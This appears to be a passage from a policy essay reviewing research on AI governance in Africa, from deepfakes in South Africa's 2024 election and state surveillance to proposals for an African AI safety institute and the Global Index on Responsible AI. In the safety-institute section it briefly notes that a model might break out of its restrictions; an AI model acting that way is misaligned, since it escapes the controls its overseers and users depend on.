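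Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Generative AI and its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections*. They could not measure the effect on votes directly, so they looked at known AI incidents, foreign interference and trust in government and the media. They found few incidents and no sign of a significant impact. They suggest that South Africans were already wary of AI fakes and that a free press helped, since 57 per cent of them trusted the news in 2024, compared with 40 per cent of people worldwide.

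Many of the falsehoods were about voting. Finlay, Makena and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the fault lines*, analysed 21 fake items from the database of Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation. Nine attacked the election process, including claims that the ink in polling-station pens evaporated and that Mozambicans were arriving to vote for the ANC. The sample is small and contains only what fact-checkers chose to examine, so it cannot show how common each kind of falsehood was. The same researchers found that fakes in Kenya and Nigeria exploited ethnic and religious tensions more often. This supports the point, which they take from a 2023 bibliography by Timcke, Hlomani and Liz Orembo, that disinformation varies with local context.

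The best evidence on the other side comes from private messages. For *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections*, Gondwe (2025) collected 22,384 messages by 6,283 users in 47 politically active WhatsApp groups between February and June 2024. He found that the Biden and Trump deepfakes circulated widely. MK supporters celebrated the Trump endorsement as a diplomatic breakthrough, although Zuma's daughter had apparently treated it as a joke. Members often dismissed corrections as propaganda or foreign meddling. Gondwe's team also flagged messages that were false or misleading, whether or not AI had produced them. Of these, 41 per cent appealed to fear, 32 per cent appealed to identity and 27 per cent imitated journalism.

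These results conflict less than they seem to. Gondwe chose politically active groups, and by "influence" he means changes in how a group talks, not in how its members vote. A few fakes could spread far among committed partisans without taking many votes from the ANC. That is the most likely reading, but nobody can confirm it without better data. Van Damme and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and social media analysis miss most WhatsApp content. In Research ICT Africa's *Call for data access for researchers studying the South African elections* (2024), the think tank and 11 other groups asked the platforms for the kind of access that researchers have in the United States and the European Union. The lack of access may partly explain why researchers have found little evidence of harm.

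All these findings also date from 2024, when the fake Trump still spoke stiltedly. Voice and video generators have improved greatly since, so a small effect then is weak evidence about elections now. *Africa's democracies must guard against local online influencer networks*, from the Institute for Security Studies, reports that participants at a Cape Town conference expected AI to make influence campaigns harder to track as they moved into smaller networks such as WhatsApp. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), whose 25 authors include Timcke, lists election interference with deepfakes among Africa's AI risks. This is a reasonable forecast, though there was little evidence of such interference in South Africa in 2024.

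### A more alarmed proposal

By January 2025, Timcke sounded more worried than he had before South Africa's May 2024 election. In *New frontiers of information manipulation hit voter choice* (2025), Timcke and Michael Hendrickse, the provincial electoral officer for the Western Cape, warn that AI and "persuasive technologies" can steer voters without their knowledge by acting on their physical and emotional reactions. They argue that poorer countries have a "detection gap" because they lack the technology to identify manipulation. They cite no example from that election and no measurement of the effects they describe.

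They want parties to declare their use of AI, and platforms to place staff with electoral authorities to decide quickly what to do about harmful content. The declaration rule is modest and practical, and would have covered the small Referendum Party, which DFRLab found campaigning with AI images of a ruined Cape Town and a gleaming one. It would do little about anonymous clips on WhatsApp, because their makers have no reason to declare anything.

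The proposed penalties are more troubling. A specialist court could imprison offenders and disqualify or deregister parties. Timcke and Hendrickse want these measures to respect the constitution, and South Africa has independent courts. But Timcke wrote in August 2025 that governments increasingly distort laws against "fake news" to suppress dissent. A law that can remove a party from the ballot over its online material would be dangerous in many of the countries he writes about.

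Timcke's May 2025 policy brief, *Focus on the democratic fundamentals*, is closer to his earlier position. He argues that AI cannot repair elections in countries with entrenched authoritarian rule, weak oversight and unequal access to technology, and that political and institutional reform should come first. The South African evidence supports him. According to a survey in Daily Maverick (2026), only 32 per cent of South Africans trust the electoral commission, and only 20 per cent do in KwaZulu-Natal. However good its software, a commission with so little public trust will struggle to rebut a rumour about its pens.

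### Surveillance and security

State surveillance may be a greater danger to African democracy than deepfakes. CIPESA's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* examines 11 countries and finds that none has a legal framework that can balance security against citizens' rights. Activists and journalists who know that cameras can identify them are less willing to attend protests. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) describes a circular logic in which software flags someone as a likely organiser and the authorities treat the flag as proof that a protest would have happened. The harm is hard to measure because prevented protests leave little trace.

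Timcke (2025), in *AI security risk in Africa*, attributes several threats to weak and uneven digital infrastructure, including surveillance, attacks on critical systems and misinformation made with AI. Research ICT Africa's *Submission on AI security risk in Africa and global governance* defines AI security risk as the potential harm from AI-powered cyberattacks and data breaches. Such harm can spread from a damaged computer system to everyone who depends on it, and the least prepared countries suffer most. Timcke argues that poor security also discourages digital investment and trade across borders.

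His brief recommends that African countries coordinate their defences, strengthen the institutions responsible and put rights at the centre of cybersecurity policy. It also recommends amending the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, to cover threats from AI.

Independent research supports the premise about weakness. In *Emerging technology policies and democracy in Africa*, Alayande, Segun and Junck (2025) studied South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia and found poor infrastructure, fragmented policies and limited capacity to carry them out. An attack could plausibly do more damage under these conditions, though the findings do not show how often attacks succeed. Weak infrastructure is a poor explanation for surveillance overreach, because a government needs working cameras and databases to follow its critics. Courts and parliaments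 restrain that surveillance, so better infrastructure without better law could make overreach worse.

In *New Technologies, Old Injustices*, an essay on encryption, Timcke is more alert to that danger and objects to leaving cybersecurity to the state's security agencies, some of whose surveillance powers have proved unconstitutional. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, which protects citizens from their own government as well as from criminals.

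He also argues that ordinary risks deserve more attention than spectacular attacks by autonomous AI. Drawing on Matthew Ford and Andrew Hoskins, he argues that an organisation relying on generic consumer and office software can have a single point of failure. An attacker might use AI to write thousands of convincing emails, and one careless reply could open the whole network. In his account, African governments are often less able to respond because spending cuts demanded by foreign lenders deprived their administrations of a generation of technical skill.

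The essay overstates how well encryption protects against ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Timcke writes that encryption helps because the attackers cannot read the data. That limits their ability to leak it, but they can lock an encrypted file as easily as any other, and the victim needs backups to recover it. He also does not discuss a problem Gondwe documents, that encryption on WhatsApp hides false claims from fact-checkers. Even so, weakening encryption would do more harm than good where the police already track activists by camera.

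### Reporting AI as a story about power

Timcke wants journalists to provide much of the scrutiny that courts and regulators neglect. In *African media must follow the money and treat AI as a story about power* (Daily Maverick, August 2025), Timcke complains that too many reporters concentrate on what AI can do and overlook who controls it. For instance, if a ministry announced an AI service that advises farmers, a technology reporter might test its advice. Timcke would also have the reporter find out who was paid, where the farmers' data went and whether the farmers received any of the profit.

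Research ICT Africa's *Why African media oversight of AI matters for the G20* draws on a brief that Timcke and Schroeder wrote for the Media20 (M20), a civil society initiative that lobbied the G20 group of large economies during South Africa's presidency. Timcke and Schroeder argue that a few companies have more power than national regulators can easily check, that Africa gets little of the profit from AI, and that journalists know too little about how governments and companies run it. According to the abstract published by GFMD, a media development network, newsrooms must also cover AI while it disrupts their own work.

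The M20 asks governments to assess the effects of algorithms they deploy, and asks the G20 to support funding for newsrooms that want expertise in AI. It also wants sanctions on governments that use disinformation laws against journalists. It has no power to impose any of these measures. The article does not identify who would fund the newsrooms, which matters because the obvious donors, governments and technology companies, are also subjects of the reporting.

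Tracing who paid for online influence would have been useful in 2024. ISS's *How did online disinformation shape South Africa's May 2024 election?* reports an active market in online influence, whose main operators also drew on contacts in neighbouring countries. Finding out who pays them would tell voters more than showing again that a video of Trump is fake. The method has limits, because at least two of the Trump replies came from users with a free voice tool who probably weren't paid. Partisans who reject fact-checks may also reject an investigation, but the electoral authorities could at least act on a record of payments.

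## Proposals for governing AI in Africa

African regulators had very few AI rules to enforce when Timcke and colleagues finished their primer in May 2024, which left journalists more to uncover. No African country had a law dedicated to AI. Mauritius licensed firms that used AI to manage investments, and 35 of the continent's 55 countries had data protection laws that covered automated decisions. A few governments, including Egypt's and Uganda's, had national AI strategies. The African Union (AU) had set up a working group in 2019 to develop a common African position on AI, but it had not yet produced anything.

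Much of the rest was soft law, meaning declarations, guidelines and frameworks that state norms no court can enforce. The primer sees some use in it, because negotiating a shared text builds trust and coalitions that may later support binding law. But soft law leaves people unsure of their legal position, and a government can easily abandon it. The primer concludes that soft law should be the beginning of regulation rather than the end. It stretches the term by including conventions and protocols, since treaties such as the Malabo Convention, which it discusses a few pages earlier, bind the states that ratify them.

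The most important addition since then is the AU Continental AI Strategy, the union's 2024 plan for developing and governing AI across its member states. Segun and colleagues report that it has 15 areas of action, one of which covers technical standards for safety and security. In that area, the AU asks governments to write flexible rules for advanced AI systems. It also calls for an annual conference on AI safety and a group of experts on what AI means for peace and security. The AU has since appointed the experts. Almost everything else is up to the member states, because the strategy is itself soft law. Segun and colleagues also find that it offers few technical measures, such as ways of detecting misinformation.

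National governments have also written AI policies. South Africa published a draft policy framework for comment in 2024, and Nigeria's 2025 strategy commits it to expanding AI literacy, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* (2026). The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* (July 2026) reports that researchers found 170 cases across 39 African countries in which a national framework covered a topic such as transparency or children's rights. Only 21 per cent of these were legally enforceable.

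Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) presents the same results more starkly. Nearly 80 per cent of the African indicators had no framework, and 4.68 per cent had fully binding rules. The figures are consistent, since about a fifth of the indicators had a framework and about a fifth of those frameworks were binding. The data stop at 30 September 2025 and miss any later laws. By then, African governments had written many more policies but still relied mostly on soft law.

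### The case for an African AI safety institute

In December 2024, Timcke proposed an African AI safety institute in *Towards Tech Self-Determination*. He starts from the fact that Africa imports almost all of its digital technology. These products come with technical codes, standards and specifications. He calls these "a kind of shadow regulation" because they limit what Africans can do with a system, although no African parliament voted for them.

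Suppose a health ministry buys diagnostic software from abroad. The manufacturer has already decided which records the software accepts, which languages it handles and how many errors are tolerable. The ministry can issue rules that require something different, but its hospitals will still have to use the product it bought. Timcke made a similar point in his 2021 book using Feenberg's idea of technical code, and here he applies it to trade.

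The institute would study how AI models work, look for applications that meet African needs, assess the social effects of AI and help countries harmonise their policies. It would also examine supply chains and watch for military and propaganda uses. Timcke considers publishing the source code insufficient because he wants to know how developers built a system, what goals they gave it and why it reached a particular decision.

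This is a long list for a new institution, and two of the jobs may conflict, because an institute that recommends applications will find it harder to condemn them. It could also document shadow regulation but have no power to change it. Governments have some of that power because they are customers. If several of them agreed to buy only systems that had passed the institute's tests, manufacturers would have a reason to adapt their products. Timcke does not propose this, although his plan to harmonise policy would make it easier.

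Most existing AI safety institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. They test what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend. Timcke finds this technical assessment too narrow and also wants to study how AI changes power, social relations and economic opportunity.

A credit-scoring system might be secure, obey the lender's instructions and still turn away market traders because they deal in cash and have no payslips. An evaluator of model behaviour would have no reason to object, but Timcke's institute would. A study of social effects, however, would be unlikely to reveal that a model can break out of its restrictions, and an African bank using such a model would be as exposed as any other. The two approaches find different faults, so Africa needs both. Timcke includes technical work on models but says much less about it.

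### An African agenda for AI safety

Rumman Chowdhury called for such an institute before Timcke did, in *Foreign Policy* in September 2024. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, an August 2025 paper by Segun, Timcke and colleagues, credits that call and makes the institute part of a plan for the whole continent. Researchers at the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, led the paper.

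Segun and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society, following the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Their examples of malicious use extend beyond elections. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives in mobile money scams. Police in Uganda say facial recognition has helped them catch more than 836 suspects, and activists worry about who else police will use it to find. Segun and colleagues also fear that armed groups will use open AI models to spread propaganda and hide their identities.

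Among the risks of malfunction, they worry most about models trained mainly on European and American data, and about power cuts that could interrupt an AI diagnosis. The wider effects include electronic waste, demand for water where it is scarce, and lost jobs. Kenya and Ghana have tried to attract outsourced office work, much of which AI can now do. The telecoms company MTN, for instance, has already introduced a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

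The evidence for these risks is uneven. The figure of 840 million cyber threats in Kenya in three months covers threats of every kind, so it is weak evidence about AI. The doubts in the paper about whether language models can handle mathematics are out of date. The argument about jobs is stronger, because it depends on what employers would save by automating the work, and those savings grow as the models improve.

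Segun and colleagues have a five-part plan:

- Governments should base AI policy on human rights and give priority to the people most vulnerable to economic harm.
- An African AI safety institute should test locally developed models, study regional risks and work on policy.
- Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach people about AI and its dangers.
- An early warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
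- The AU should hold an annual forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of ten years.

The early warning system is the riskiest proposal. It would scan social media, messaging and radio in real time and flag "incendiary narratives" in languages such as Kiswahili and Oromo, so that journalists, communities and the authorities could respond. But according to the paper that proposes it, many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition, and they might use a list of flagged messages to target their critics. Scanning private messages would also require bypassing the encryption that Timcke has defended elsewhere. The language benchmarks are much safer, because researchers can use them to test a model without monitoring anybody.

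Parts of the plan have led to new organisations. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the think tank runs with the University of Cape Town. The hub's leaders, Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams, co-wrote the 2025 paper. One of the hub's projects works with community organisations to record the harm that AI does to women and girls. In February 2026 the think tank also helped to launch the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of 15 organisations from Africa, India and Latin America. These are results within a year, but the hub is a research and training partnership that the AU does not run, not the continental institute in the plan.

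### Money, expertise and access

A continental institute would need computing power, which is scarce in Africa. Segun and colleagues report that less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers are in Africa, compared with about 75 per cent in the Global North. They acknowledge that this makes it difficult for African researchers to run complex automated tests on frontier models. They propose that the institute "work to secure access to advanced compute" and point to a coalition that is trying to expand the supply, but they give no budget.

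Timcke admitted in 2024 that African institutions struggle to investigate frontier models before their release, but he called this an opportunity for approaches that put local knowledge first. That is too optimistic in general, because knowing a society well does not reveal what an unreleased model can do. Local knowledge is more useful for some kinds of testing. For example, a Wolof speaker with only ordinary access to a chatbot can find out whether it gives dangerous medical advice in Wolof, which safety institutes elsewhere are unlikely to check.

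More computing power would not solve the problem of access to models either. Developers decide who may test a system before its release, and a small institute has little to offer them in return. Segun and colleagues want the AU forum to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all its members. This is the most promising part of their proposal, since 55 countries together are a much larger market than any one of them. Kenya also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and could share what it learns there.

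Expertise also depends partly on money. In an article on African civil society, the Global Center on AI Governance complains that local research centres rarely get funds for long-term studies and so spend their time catching up with the latest issue. Under the plan, investment would come from companies as well as charities. But Timcke had warned that a safety institute could become a "legitimation tool" for corporate interests, and neither he nor the 2025 paper proposes a rule about whose money to refuse.

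The think tank's annual report lists Google and Meta among its research partners, and it first taught its course on the economics of AI in Africa as a fully funded programme with Google. These ties do not show that either company influenced the work, and the Canadian and British governments' development programmes fund the safety hub. Still, an institute that investigated Google would be more credible if it did not need Google's support.

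### Eight pictures of African AI

A continental plan also requires some agreement about what AI in Africa is for. In a July 2026 article for Africa Is a Country, Nyamnjoh and Timcke describe eight competing "frames", or pictures of the continent that draw attention to some people and problems and away from others.

They place the AU Continental AI Strategy in the "African renaissance 2.0" frame, in which AI lets Africa skip the usual route through industrialisation and grow rich by modernising its technology, with the government planner as the hero. The frame leaves out debt, dependence on foreign infrastructure and unequal ownership, though these are a large part of why a shortcut looks so attractive. This reading describes the strategy's ambitions well, but it is partial. Segun and colleagues, including Timcke, had earlier credited the AU with recognising that AI could worsen inequality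 and with calling for safeguards.

The vulnerability frame presents Africa as exposed to surveillance, bias and exclusion, and focuses on the people harmed. Nyamnjoh and Timcke call this frame "ethically indispensable" because it deals with harm that is already happening. Its weakness is that it shows Africans mainly as people who need protection. Much of the 2025 safety paper, with its long list of dangers, fits this description. But the paper also calls for Africans to test models, write policy and bargain with companies, which partly corrects this picture.

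Writers who use the anti-colonial frame trace the minerals, data and labour that leave Africa and ask who owns what is made with them. They show that Africa is already part of the AI industry, on poor terms, so taking part is not enough to solve its problems. Nyamnjoh and Timcke object that the frame can overlook differences among Africans and hide the bargains they strike. For example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya in 2024. An anti-colonial critic would ask what the companies stood to gain. Kenyan officials' aims and concessions matter just as much, as does which Kenyans will benefit.

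The objection applies to the primer and also to Timcke's own 2024 essay on the safety institute, although the article does not mention his earlier work. The essay describes the continent as a possible site of "digital colonialism" and refers to "African interests" as if a minister, a mine owner and a data labeller all shared them. Timcke and Nyamnjoh still value the anti-colonial account for what it reveals about ownership, but they now treat it as one incomplete account among several, which is an improvement.

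Supporters of the sovereignty frame want African states to control infrastructure, public purchasing and technical standards themselves, as in South Africa's national policy on data and cloud computing. Nyamnjoh and Timcke reply that a government can declare authority over systems it does not control, especially if it rents foreign cloud services and relies on consultants. Segun and colleagues cite a 2020 report alleging that China spied on the African Union's headquarters through cameras supplied by Huawei. The Chinese government denied the allegation.

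Supporters of sovereignty also tend to assume that the state will use its power for the public's benefit. That is a serious mistake where the police use facial recognition against the opposition. The safety institute raises the same problem. Timcke calls it "an assertion of self-determination" but does not explain how it would stay independent of governments as well as companies.

The remaining frames have similar limits. Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relations with others, gives AI ethics a richer vocabulary but does not redistribute money or authority. Campaigners for linguistic justice want AI to work in languages such as Yoruba and Zulu, though a foreign company could still own the system. Market pragmatists want uniform rules across borders to attract investors, but may overlook workers. Admirers of frugal innovation celebrate small models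 that run on cheap devices, but can end up treating scarcity as a virtue.

Nyamnjoh and Timcke expect the frames to mix, so that a government might use anti-colonial language to justify its own control. They also claim that frames shape reality, because people build institutions to serve whatever a frame highlights. The second claim is plausible, but they trace no budget, law or institution back to a frame. A government may just as well choose its policy first and find suitable language afterwards. Researchers could test the claim by comparing what national strategies emphasise with what governments later fund.

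### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI, a country-by-country measure of AI governance based on human rights, supplies some of the evidence such a comparison would need. Research ICT Africa announced in November 2021 that it would lead the project, then planned to cover 100 countries. In *Designing a Rights-Based Global Index on Responsible AI* (2022), Adams, the principal investigator, called AI a "wicked problem", meaning a complex policy problem that is hard even to define. She was then at Research ICT Africa, according to her profile at APRI, a policy institute. She later founded the Global Center on AI Governance, which now runs the index.

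*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), the first edition of the index, covers 138 countries, including 41 in Africa. A researcher in each country answered 98 questions on each of 19 topics, or 1,862 in all. The questions covered the government's frameworks and actions, and the work of universities, companies and civil society groups. The team converted the answers to scores out of 100. It then adjusted the scores using World Bank and Freedom House data on matters such as corruption and the rule of law, so that a policy counts for less where the state is unlikely to carry it out, and weighted and combined the results.

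The adjustment is sensible, but it means a low score partly reflects a country's general standard of government rather than its handling of AI. Adams and colleagues also state that they did not measure whether actual AI systems meet responsible standards, how good the frameworks are, or what Big Tech does in each country.

On safety, accuracy and reliability, Africa had the lowest average of any region in the first edition, and only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed showed any activity. Only Kenya had evidence of government frameworks and government action as well as work outside government. The framework that Segun and colleagues describe is only a passage in Kenya's digital masterplan about the need for a future AI plan. Adams and colleagues reasonably add that governments are unlikely to prioritise AI where few people use it.

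The second edition came out on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. It covers 135 countries and distinguishes more carefully between having a framework and implementing it. Africa averaged 22 out of 100, compared with 35 worldwide. Nigeria led the continent with about 46, followed by Egypt, Kenya, Ghana and Benin. Governments had implemented about 66 per cent of African frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20 per cent of those on ethics and sustainability. The Global Center on AI Governance also reports cases of "unacceptable-risk AI" in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, so a relatively high score does not rule out misuse.

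Timcke's connection to the index is indirect. The 2024 report does not list him as an author or contributor, although it does list his colleagues Alison Gillwald, Nawal Omar and Zara Schroeder. Five of its seven authors also wrote the 2025 safety paper with him. Research ICT Africa, where he worked, first led the project and was later one of its partner organisations. AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI* does not name it among the organisations running the second edition. Timcke's Tech Policy Press profile does not list the index among his projects, and there is no sign that he had a personal role in it.

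In the primer, Timcke and colleagues consider "responsible AI" frameworks necessary but not sufficient, because a government can adopt all the right principles and leave exploitation untouched. Kenya ranks third in Africa on the index, yet workers there who labelled text for OpenAI earned $2 an hour or less. The United States, where OpenAI is based, scores about 53, higher than any African country. These national scores describe what each government does, so they do not measure how the gains from a contract are divided between countries.

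The index does cover labour, though, and its data here are more useful than the primer's general calls to end exploitation. In the second edition, 72 countries had frameworks for teaching workers new skills, but only 39 had frameworks for protecting workers. Few dealt with the right to organise or bargain collectively when AI changes people's jobs. A Kenyan union could use those findings to ask a minister for a specific law.
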